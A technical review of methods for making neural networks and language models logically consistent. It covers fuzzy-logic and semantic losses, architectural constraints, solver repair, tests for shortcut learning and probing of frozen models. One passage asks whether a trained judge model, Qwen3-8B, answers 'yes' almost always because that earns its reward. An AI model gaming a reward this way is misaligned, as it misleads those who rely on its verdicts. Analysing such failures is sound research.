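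Real Logic also covers "for all" and "there exists". For n cases with truth values aᵢ, "for all" becomes

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

where a larger p gives more weight to the worst cases. With truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.7 for p = 1 and 0.59 for p = 2, and it approaches 0.3 as p grows.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares multiplication with several other ways to compute "and", including min(a, b) and max(a + b − 1, 0). These two are the upper and lower limits that probability theory sets for P(A and B), given P(A) = a and P(B) = b. When a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, multiplication gives 0.72, the upper limit is 0.8 and the lower limit is 0.7. Each fuzzy logic assigns a single value in this range, even though P(A) and P(B) alone don't determine P(A and B).

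The choice of formula for "and" has large effects on training. The minimum passes a gradient only to the less true of the two statements. The formula max(0, a + b − 1) passes no gradient when a + b is below 1. Van Krieken and colleagues show that when it is extended to "for all" over n cases, only a fraction 1/n! of the possible sets of truth values produces a gradient, which is 1 in 120 for five cases. Multiplication does better, but its gradient vanishes when both values are 0, where the conjunction is as false as it can be. Badreddine and colleagues avoid this by keeping the values slightly away from 0, but the result no longer matches the logic exactly.

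### The implication problem

A network can satisfy "if A then B" by denying A, as happened with the blue objects. The gradient of semantic loss shows when to expect this. For this formula,

L = −ln(1 − a(1 − b))

Suppose A is "Lyon is in France", B is "Lyon is in Europe", and the network assigns them probabilities a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The expression inside the logarithm is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Lowering a reduces the loss at a rate of (1 − b)/0.52 = 1.54, and raising b reduces it at a rate of a/0.52 = 1.15. The gradient therefore pushes more strongly toward lowering the probability that Lyon is in France than toward raising the probability that it is in Europe.

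If a and b move freely in very small steps along the gradient, a² − (1 − b)² stays constant at 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The loss reaches zero when a = 0 or b = 1. A negative constant rules out b = 1, so the network ends with a = 0 and b = 1 − √0.28, about 0.47. It satisfies the rule by assigning 0 to the statement that Lyon is in France, while its value for the statement that Lyon is in Europe stays near one half.

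The outcome depends on whether a + b starts above or below 1. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a network that rates an object 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" under the rule that ravens are black. After training, it could rate the object about 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black". When they multiply the truth values of all cases and take the logarithm, they get the same gradient as semantic loss. They suggest that semantic loss shares many of the practical problems of fuzzy logic.

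DL2 can be even more lopsided. For the rule "if P(A) is at least 0.9, then P(B) is at least 0.9", with P(A) = 0.95 and P(B) = 0.2, the loss is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. The gradient has size 0.7 for P(A) and 0.05 for P(B), so the loss pushes fourteen times harder to lower P(A), which denies the premise, than to raise P(B).

Denying the "if" part is sometimes correct. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that most objects are neither ravens nor black, so when a network reports a raven that isn't black, "raven" is more likely to be the error. They tested this on handwritten digits with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". Adding the rules with the multiplication-based logic raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.5%, even though only 8% of the gradient on the implications went to the "then" part. The gradient against the "if" part was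 in the right direction 99% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because two random images are both zeros only about 1% of the time and denying that they are is nearly always correct.

Other formulas for implication put almost all of their gradient on the "then" part, and in the same experiments they scored lower than training without rules. One that never lowers the "if" part scored 90.5%. Another, which assigns the value b/a when the "if" part's value a is larger than the "then" part's value b, scored 93.6%, and hardly any of its gradients on the "then" part were correct. Switching off the gradient on the "if" part is therefore not enough to fix the problem.

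Including the facts in the constraint does help. If the training data establishes that Lyon is in France, the constraint becomes "A, and if A then B". This is true only when both statements are true, so its semantic loss is −ln(ab). At a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, gradient descent raises a at a rate of 1.67 and b at a rate of 5.

Badreddine and colleagues offer another solution for when it is already known which cases meet the condition. Their guarded quantifier applies the "then" part only to those cases. In their example, three cases have "then" values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the first doesn't meet the condition. An ordinary implication counts the first case as fully true, which gives an average of 0.83. The guarded quantifier leaves that case out, which gives an average of 0.75, and sends no gradient to it.

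The most effective combination in van Krieken and colleagues' experiments reached 98.0%, but it mixed operators from different fuzzy logics and no longer obeyed the usual logical laws. The loss that improves a network most may therefore be a poor measure of how well the network obeys logic, so training with one formula and measuring violations with another is safer.

### Fine-tuning language models

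These losses can be applied to text as well as images. The probability that a language model answers "yes" to "Is Paris in France?" depends smoothly on the model's weights, so it can go into any of the formulas above. Li, Gupta and colleagues did something similar with BERT in 2019, turning rules about entailment and contradiction into extra loss terms.

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) applied semantic loss to large language models by fine-tuning them on a limited set of facts and rules connecting those facts. They report that the models became more consistent with the facts and rules than several alternatives, contradicted themselves less, and carried some of the improvement over to related facts outside the training data. Training on facts as well as rules matters because of the implication problem, in which a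 model trained on rules alone could satisfy them by denying their conditions.

Suppose a user asks a model whether a claim about Paris is true and, in a separate conversation, whether its negation is true. The model answers "yes" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. The two sampled answers are independent, so there is a 42% chance that they are both "yes" or both "no". Semantic loss is lowest when this chance is zero. That is a sensible target for someone who reads only the answers, but the wrong one for someone who wants the model's probabilities to express real uncertainty, since it pushes a model that should assign 0.6 and 0.4 towards 1 and 0.

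Dragonevskiy's more recent experiment penalised incoherent probabilities instead, and some runs collapsed into constant answers of 0.5 or into extreme probabilities that were coherent but uninformative. A penalty on P(A) + P(not A) − 1 is zero or nearly zero in both cases. Semantic loss would penalise the constant 0.5 but not the extremes.

### Constraints in the architecture

A constraint can also be built into the network. In the simplest case, the network computes a single number z for a statement A and sets P(A) = σ(z) and P(not A) = σ(−z), which always sum to 1. If a network already computes separate scores for the two sentences, a final step can take half their difference as z. For the Paris example, with scores of 2.20 and −0.41, this changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.79 and 0.21. When A entails B, the network can compute P(B) and a second number q between 0 and 1, and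 set P(A) = q × P(B), so that P(A) never exceeds P(B).

*MultiplexNet* (2021) extends this idea to more complex formulas. It is designed to satisfy the constraints fully by compiling them into the network's output, with no added loss term.

These constraints hold for any weights, including random ones, so satisfying them is not evidence of learning. They also have to be wired to the right groups of outputs. A designer can specify the groups once for ten digit classes, but with a language model, something has to recognise that one sentence negates another. If a user words the negation in an unexpected way, the guarantee doesn't apply.

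### Formal derivations as training data

Another method changes the training text and keeps the loss and architecture the same. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained small language models on formal proofs before showing them any English. They collected 247 rules of inference from three branches of logic. One is *modus ponens*, by which Q follows from "if P then Q" and P. A program started from a conclusion, worked backwards through up to ten rules to find premises that lead to it, and made copies of each proof with different symbols. Each model received the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion, and had to predict the next step.

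After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, Cheng and colleagues discarded the parts of the model tied to logical symbols and kept the other 220 million weights. They then trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Three comparison models used the same architecture and English text. One was first trained on sequences of nested brackets, another was first trained on procedures such as sorting, and the third was trained only on English. The first two used about as many symbolic tokens as the logic model, so they help separate the effect of logic from the effect of any structured warm-up.

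| First stage | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 76.8% |

The tasks covered skills such as manipulating strings, forming words and reading comprehension. The logic model reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the model with no first stage. When Cheng and colleagues removed 40% of each model's weights, the logic model lost 14.4% of its original accuracy, while the model with no first stage lost 24.7%. The logic and bracket models tied on plain text prediction, about 1% ahead of the model with no first stage, and the bracket model did slightly better on a test of grammar.

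Each condition in the comparison had one full training run, so an unknown part of the differences is due to chance. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with a symbolic first stage reached 80%. This favours those models because it excludes any task that only the ordinary model could do.

More importantly for logical constraints, the experiment didn't test reasoning or consistency, so it doesn't show whether the model would give "Paris is in France" and its negation probabilities that sum closer to 1. Cheng and colleagues wanted to use proofs to prepare a model for language, and the results support that use. The results still matter to researchers who look for logical structure in pretrained models, because a model with proofs in its training data could have learned that structure from them.

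### Repairing answers with a solver

BeliefBank corrects a model's answers after the model has given them, so it neither trains the model to obey logic nor finds logical structure inside it. Its solver treats the correction as a weighted MaxSAT problem. Each answer and each rule has a weight, and the solver looks for the set of truth values that minimizes the total weight of the answers and rules violated.

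Suppose a model answers "yes" to "A bat is a mammal" with a weight of 0.9 and "yes" to "A bat is a bird" with a weight of 0.6, and a rule that nothing is both has a weight of 1. Keeping both answers carries a penalty of 1, flipping "mammal" a penalty of 0.9, and flipping "bird" a penalty of 0.6. The solver chooses the smallest penalty, so it correctly flips "bird". If "bird" had a higher weight than "mammal", the solver would flip the correct answer instead, and the result would be just as consistent.

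*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that collects several candidate answers to each question. A second model estimates which answers support or contradict each other, and a solver picks the best combination. This removes the need to write the rules by hand, but the solver enforces the second model's estimates even when they are wrong.

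Repair works only on answers given to the solver together. Two users who each ask one question in separate conversations get no benefit unless the system stores and compares their answers. Training can affect any answer because it changes the model that produces it.

### Guarantees

A loss term encourages a network to obey a constraint but doesn't guarantee that it will. The task loss may favor violating the constraint, and even a constraint loss of zero covers only the inputs used to calculate it. Slusarz and colleagues describe a stronger procedure, in which researchers train the network on the constraint, use a separate program to verify that the network satisfies it, and repeat both steps if needed. Successful verification proves mathematically that the constraint holds for every input in a specified range. Verification is computationally demanding, and for a language model it is hard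 even to specify the range of all sentences that express a negation.

| Method | Guaranteed | Only encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss, DL2, Real Logic | Nothing about new inputs | Fewer violations, on training cases and elsewhere |
| Constraint in the architecture | The constraint, for the outputs it connects | Accuracy |
| Formal proofs as training data | Valid steps in the training data | Logical behaviour in the model |
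| Solver | The lowest total weight of broken answers and rules, if the solver finds the optimum | Accuracy, and consistency wherever breaking a rule costs less than changing an answer |

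## Evidence that training taught logic and not a shortcut

A low training loss shows only that a network fits its training cases. Suppose a developer penalises violations of the negation constraint on 10,000 pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", until the probabilities in every pair sum to 1. The network may have learned what "not" does. Or it may have memorised the pairs, learned a shortcut that works only for sentences of this form, or learned to assign 0.5 to every sentence. All four would bring the penalty to zero, so the developer can tell them apart only by testing the network on other sentences.

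| What the test needs | Example | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen content | Cities and rivers absent from the training data | The network memorised the training statements |
| Unseen formula types | Train on "not A", test on "not both A and B" | The network learned a pattern tied to one wording or connective |
| Greater depth | Train on proofs of up to three steps, test on six | The network learned short proofs as templates |
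| A baseline trained on the same data without the constraint | The same sentences and labels, with λ = 0 | The improvement came from the extra data or from practice with the format |
| A check for vacuous satisfaction | Accuracy, and how often the network gives each answer | The network meets the constraint with uninformative answers |

None of these tests can replace another. A network that answers 0.5 to everything does as well on new cities as on old ones, and a network can handle new cities perfectly without having learned "and".

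### New words from the same generator

The test on unseen content is the easiest of these to pass. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) fine-tuned three pretrained language models, RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra, to judge whether a set of English sentences is satisfiable, meaning that they could all be true together. For example, "Every artist is a beekeeper", "No beekeeper is a dentist" and "Some artist is a dentist" are not satisfiable. A program generated 60,000 training problems of 15 to 30 sentences for each of five restricted fragments of English, and a theorem prover supplied the answers. The test problems used different nouns and verbs from the training problems. The models' average accuracy was between 74% and 94%, depending on the fragment, compared with about 50% for guessing.

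Accuracy mostly held up on problems of 30 to 45 sentences, but this doesn't show success at greater depth, because most of the extra sentences were padding. Proving a contradiction took 3.58 sentences on average in the longer problems and 3.50 in the shorter ones. Schlegel and colleagues did find lower accuracy on contradictions with longer proofs. Models trained mostly on easy contradictions recognised 93% of those with proofs of at most 12 lines, averaged over the five fragments, but only 68% of those with proofs of 42 lines or more.

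Models trained on long proofs had the opposite weakness. In a fragment with clauses such as "who is a dentist", they recognised 99% of the contradictions with long proofs but only 33% of those with short ones. Someone who had learned the rules would not find the shorter proofs harder. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to the settings of the program that generated the problems.

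A model can succeed on longer chains of reasoning than it was trained on and still do poorly on other problems in the same fragment. After training on purpose-built contradictions with chains of two to six links, RoBERTa scored 96% on chains of up to ten. It scored 54%, barely above chance, on randomly generated problems in the same fragment, even though the purpose-built problems covered every kind of contradiction the fragment allows.

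In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners over Knowledge?* (2020), Kassner, Krojer and Schütze trained BERT on synthetic facts that followed known rules. BERT learned negation for pairs of antonyms, where it could use word co-occurrence as a shortcut, but it did not learn a general rule for negation.

### The paradox of learning to reason

A shortcut can survive even when the training data covers every kind of problem in the test. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave BERT lists of facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("if smart and cautious, sad"), and asked whether another statement followed from them. The adjectives were interchangeable labels, so outside knowledge couldn't help. Each problem had at most 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and needed at most six reasoning steps.

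Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem in this task that takes up to n − 2 steps. They confirmed this by setting the weights by hand, and the resulting network solved all problems of up to ten steps. It remained open whether training would find such weights.

Two programs generated the training problems. One chose facts and rules at random, then derived which statements followed. The other first assigned which statements would be true, then chose facts and rules to match. Either program can produce any of the possible problems.

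| Training problems | Tested on "rules first" | Tested on "answers first" |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | 69.2% | 99.0% |

A model trained on both kinds of problems scored 95.6% on a mixture of the two, but 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered version of the "answers first" program.

BERT's failure on "answers first" problems is partly due to the number of rules. Adding a rule never invalidates a proof, so a problem with more rules tends to have more provable statements. In the "rules first" data, the answer was "true" for 50% of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. BERT could therefore do well by relying partly on the rule count. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building a balanced version of the data, in which the count no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. At depth six, the original BERT's accuracy fell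 from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced data. A BERT trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on "answers first" problems instead of 57.3%, so the rule count explains some of the failure but not most of it.

Removing more shortcuts quickly increases the amount of data needed. Among "rules first" problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". Restricting the average rule length to a narrow range raises this to 97.5%, and also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises it to 99.1%. Only 9 in 1,000 of the remaining problems have the answer "false", so building a balanced set requires a pool of problems 1/(2 × 0.009), or about 56, times as large as the set. Other statistics that nobody has thought to balance may also predict the answer.

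Ordinary held-out examples come from the same program as the training examples and have the same statistical patterns, so a network that relies on those patterns will pass a test on them. A claim that training taught a model logic therefore needs a sixth kind of test, on problems from a different source.

The 2022 studies used small models that answered directly, but larger models that write out their reasoning have had similar trouble. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on logic problems, then reworded the rules without changing their meaning. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, about 20 percentage points more than when a model answered the same problem twice. Explaining the relevant laws of logic in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the reworded problems from 67.7% to 70.4% but lowered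 Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Training on implications, testing on De Morgan

Liu and colleagues then tried to train the problem away with a method called LoGIST. Their problems give facts and rules about a person and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. A program rewrites the rules in three ways:

- Material implication turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B".
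- Double negation turns "A" into "not not A".
- De Morgan's laws turn "A or B" into "not both not-A and not-B".

A mixed version uses a randomly chosen form for each step. The training set contained 1,500 problems with ordinary if-then rules and none of the rewritten forms. The test set contained 900 new problems in the original form and in each of the others. The inconsistency rate is the share of problems on which the model's answer differs between the original and rewritten versions.

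The LoGIST experiments used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that rewarded correct final answers. For each method, one model was trained normally and one with LoGIST, which gives the model a decision diagram along with the text. The diagram is a flowchart that checks one fact after another and ends in TRUE or FALSE. A program builds it from a formal version of the problem. A small separate network, the encoder, then converts the diagram into a vector, which some of Llama's layers combine with their own activations.

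| Rewritten form | Supervised | Supervised + LoGIST | PPO | PPO + LoGIST | GRPO | GRPO + LoGIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material implication | 25.7% | 20.1% | 31.5% | 15.3% | 38.1% | 19.9% |
| Double negation | 18.4% | 14.2% | 29.7% | 15.9% | 32.5% | 20.1% |
| De Morgan | 17.9% | 13.1% | 32.0% | 15.9% | 34.7% | 22.4% |
| Mixed | 19.0% | 15.8% | 30.6% | 13.9% | 37.1% | 16.6% |

For PPO on De Morgan, LoGIST halves the inconsistency rate, from 32.0% to 15.9%. Both figures come from models already trained on the same implications, so they don't show whether either model is more consistent than the Llama model they started from. Supervised fine-tuning without LoGIST reaches 17.9%, so switching from PPO to supervised fine-tuning reduces inconsistency almost as much as adding LoGIST to PPO.

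The design meets several of the conditions for claiming that training taught logic. The rewritten forms were absent from the fine-tuning data, and each LoGIST model has a matching baseline. With PPO, LoGIST raised accuracy on the De Morgan problems from 59.0% to 64.5% and left it almost unchanged on the original ones, at 70.8% compared with 71.0%. The improvement therefore didn't come from always answering "uncertain", because a model that did so would never change its answer but would get problems with other answers wrong. The design doesn't test greater depth, because the same procedure generated the training and test problems.

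A more serious difficulty is that the model also receives the diagram during the test. Equivalent versions of a problem produce the same diagram, so LoGIST gives Llama the same vector for both. Some of the agreement could come from that vector, even if Llama has not become better at reading "not both".

The diagram can contain the answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues' paper, the first line checks whether Aurora contributes to film preservation, and "no" leads straight to FALSE. The premises can therefore hold only if she does contribute, so that line alone is enough to answer a question about whether she does.

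Liu and colleagues ran three controls that bear on this:

- They gave the supervised model the diagram as text. On the mixed problems, accuracy barely moved, from 63.5% to 63.9%, and inconsistency rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. Having the information is therefore not enough.
- They gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, an encoder that had not learned to tell diagrams apart. Accuracy on the mixed problems was 59.5%, compared with 62.0% for the full method and 59.0% for the GRPO baseline, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain.
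- They built the test diagrams from the original Llama's own translations of the text into logic, 73.6% of which had the right structure on the mixed problems. The GRPO model scored 65.6%, compared with 66.8% with correct diagrams and 62.7% without LoGIST.

These are good controls for accuracy. A more direct test of consistency would be to run the trained model without the diagram, or with the diagram of an unrelated problem. If the inconsistency rate stayed near 16%, Llama would have learned something about De Morgan's laws. If it rose back to 32%, the improvement would have come from the diagrams. The results so far support the claim that Llama and the diagram builder together became more consistent on unfamiliar forms, but they are much weaker support for the claim that Llama alone did.

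### A judge that answers "yes"

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), is a harder case. A judge model reads a conversation and decides whether the AI's response broke any rule in a set, so its verdict on the set should be the disjunction of its verdicts on the individual rules. The judge may also answer "unsure". If "yes" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, the verdict on the set should equal the highest verdict on any single rule.

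Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In one scenario, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when given that rule among the others. When instructed to go through every rule, the judges broke the constraint in 40% to 72% of scenarios.

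They then trained two judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO. Before training, each model judged every rule separately, twice per scenario. The main reward was the estimated probability that a new verdict on the full set of rules matched the highest of those separate verdicts. A penalty discouraged the model from changing its verdicts on single rules, which would have been another way to make them agree with the verdict on the full set.

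On 500 new scenarios, Gemma's inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Qwen's also fell substantially, but after training Qwen almost always answered "yes" for the full set.

| Change after training | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the full set that changed | 36.4% | 81.6% |
| Verdicts on single rules that changed | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| Answers for the full set | A mix of "yes", "unsure" and "no" | Almost always "yes" |

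With 57 rules, "yes" is usually the consistent answer to whether any rule was violated. If a judge checking each rule separately found it violated in 5% of scenarios, independently of the others, it would find at least one violation in 1 − 0.95^57, or about 95%, of scenarios. A model that ignored the conversation and always answered "yes" would then be inconsistent only about 5% of the time. The 5% violation rate is invented, but the list includes rules such as "be curious" and "be creative", which an ordinary response can easily break.

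Qwen's behaviour could mean that it learned to look for a single violation and found one nearly everywhere, in which case the constraint requires a "yes". It could also mean that Qwen learned that "yes" earns the reward. The inconsistency rate would be low in both cases. Scenarios with no violations according to the separate verdicts would distinguish the two explanations, as would small rulesets, for which a constant "yes" is often wrong.

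Liao and colleagues checked for shortcuts. The single-rule verdicts changed little, so neither model reached agreement mainly by rewriting them. Gemma gave a mix of answers, which rules out a constant response. Its average reasoning about the full set grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, which fits their observation that it examined each rule in more depth. They note that Qwen's single-rule verdicts remained varied, which shows that it could still distinguish between scenarios, but not that it used this ability for the full set.

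It isn't clear that training taught even Gemma the logic. The prompt told the judges to answer "yes" if the response violated any applicable rule. Before training, they already followed this instruction within a single output, where their overall verdicts almost always matched the single-rule verdicts they had just listed. They erred by judging each rule more leniently when it appeared among the others. Clarifying the ruleset, with the same Gemma judge and no training, made about 18% to 21% of scenarios consistent and 4% inconsistent, which suggests that the wording was part of the problem.

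The training also rewarded Gemma for listing a verdict on every rule and for matching its overall verdict to the list. The comparison is between Gemma before and after all this training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the consistency reward from the effects of the others. A third model, trained on the same scenarios with only the formatting rewards, would provide the missing baseline. The evidence best supports the claim that training made Gemma's verdicts on unseen scenarios agree more across two ways of asking.

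### What success leaves undecided

Training could have changed a network that passes all these tests in several ways. It might have altered how the middle layers represent "not both A and B", or altered only the last layers, which turn representations into answers. Liu and colleagues looked for logical structure in the vectors behind LoGIST by measuring whether an extra reasoning step shifts the vector in a similar direction across problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the diagram encoder scored 0.91 and Llama's own activations scored 0.36, so the regularity was mainly in the encoder, which they had added. To tell whether Llama's representations had changed, they would have to compare its activations before and after training.

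Better answers after training also don't show that the model gained a new ability. Llama's pretraining text very probably included De Morgan's laws, so the model may have already seen logical forms that were absent from its 1,500 fine-tuning problems. Gemma could already combine its verdicts with "or" before Liao and colleagues trained it.

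## Reading logical structure from a frozen model

One way to find out whether Llama already represented forms such as "not both A and B" before fine-tuning is to fit a probe to the original model. The argument from a successful probe to a claim about pretraining runs as follows:

1. The researcher did not change the model's weights.
2. The probe succeeds on cases that played no part in fitting it.
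3. The probe is too simple to compute the property itself.
4. Surface features of the input, such as the word "not", do not give the property away.
5. So pretraining made the structure available in the activations.

A probe can reach high accuracy even if one of the premises is false, so each needs its own check.

### Frozen weights

Results can depend heavily on whether the model's weights stayed fixed, which is easy to check. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) put a small classifier on top of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. They tested it on RuleTaker, a set of true-or-false questions about short lists of facts and rules. Accuracy was 99.8% when they trained the classifier and the model together, but 50.0%, the same as guessing, when they froze the model and trained only the classifier.

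A chat model's weights also reflect fine-tuning, so researchers need to probe the base model to support a claim about pretraining, if the developer has released it.

### Unseen cases

A linear probe on activations of D numbers can match any true-or-false labelling of D + 1 points, unless the points lie in a special arrangement, such as three on a line. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) fitted probes to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on 2,400 statements, with 5,120 numbers per activation. Those probes could have matched random labels for all 2,400 statements perfectly, so only their accuracy on held-out statements is evidence.

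A random held-out sample can also mislead if a program generated all the statements from a few templates, because the test statements will be near copies of the training statements. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) avoids this by never using the same template for both training and testing.

The error can also lower a probe's score. When Marks probed a model with shuffled weights, some probes scored below 50%, which he attributed to the full dataset being balanced. Suppose the dataset has five true and five false statements about India, and the training sample includes all five true ones and three false ones. The two left for testing are both false, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong.

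Testing a probe on statements about new cities is not enough to check for logical constraints. A statement and its negation always have opposite correct labels, so a probe fitted to both kinds of sentence has indirectly learned from the negation constraint. A stricter test is to fit the probe only to affirmative statements and then try it on negated ones.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that passes on unseen cases may have read the property from the activations, or it may have worked the property out from simpler information in them, such as which words the sentence contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary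 a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
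| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a lot, since it gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

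A control task for truth could give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. If the test reuses cities from the training data, accuracy on these labels shows how well a probe could do by memorising cities. If all the test cities are new, no probe can do better than chance on the random labels, so selectivity gives no information beyond the ordinary accuracy.

Researchers have adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a model's written reasoning and uses probes to predict whether transplanting them into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes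 in the main comparison score higher than this control, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average margin is 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates the representation genuinely encodes the property. If most of the negated statements in a dataset are false, a probe can score well on truth just by detecting "not". It would still fail to predict random city labels, so its selectivity would be high.

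The method itself has also drawn objections. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads parts of speech through a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method got 74.5% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that success on random tags may not be due entirely to the probe.

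These are good reasons not to rank probes by selectivity. But if a probe fits random labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is still weak evidence about the model.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose a sender must transmit a list of labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the matching activations. If both have the same probe and the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits for p = 0.95.

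The receiver has no probe at the start, so the cost has to include building one. In one version of the method, the sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both sides fit a probe to that block and use it to compress the next one, then refit the probe to everything sent so far, and continue in this way to the end. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe fitted to the first i blocks gives to the next block's labels.

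For example, 1,000 true-or-false labels take 1,000 bits to encode without compression. Suppose a probe guesses for the first 100 examples, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. If another probe guesses for the first 800 examples before reaching the same level, its total is about 815 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first found a much clearer pattern in the activations.

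Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context enters, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length was correctly shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. One layer higher, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and description length in none.

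Description length also varied less than accuracy with details of the fitting. The ranking of ELMo's top two layers by accuracy reversed when Voita and Titov changed the random seed. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other choices that can affect a probe's accuracy, including the optimiser, the regularisation strength, when to stop fitting and how to split the data.

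### Untrained networks

A simple probe with a short description length could still detect something the architecture provides without training. The standard check is to probe a network with the same architecture and random weights.

Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe got 96.3% of parts of speech right from that network's output and 96.6% from ELMo's second trained layer, so training the network made little difference to accuracy. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

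The gap is wider for tasks that depend on how words relate to each other. On semantic role labelling (identifying who did what to whom), Voita and Titov found that ELMo's first layer reached 91.9% accuracy with a description length of 212 kilobits, while a randomised version reached 84.4% with 365 kilobits. They report one exception, in identifying phrases that refer to the same thing, where one of their two ways of computing description length gave the second trained layer a slightly longer code than the random one.

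The contrast can be sharper for truth. Marks shuffled the weights within each part of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Linear probes could then no longer tell true statements about cities from false ones, though they could still detect "not". A probe's success is therefore evidence of training when it reads truth values, but not when it only detects "not".

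### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They define the information that a representation R carries about a property T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A network computes R from the sentence S, and computation can lose information about T but can't add any. So R never carries more information about T than S does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. In that case one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, and the two carry exactly the same amount.

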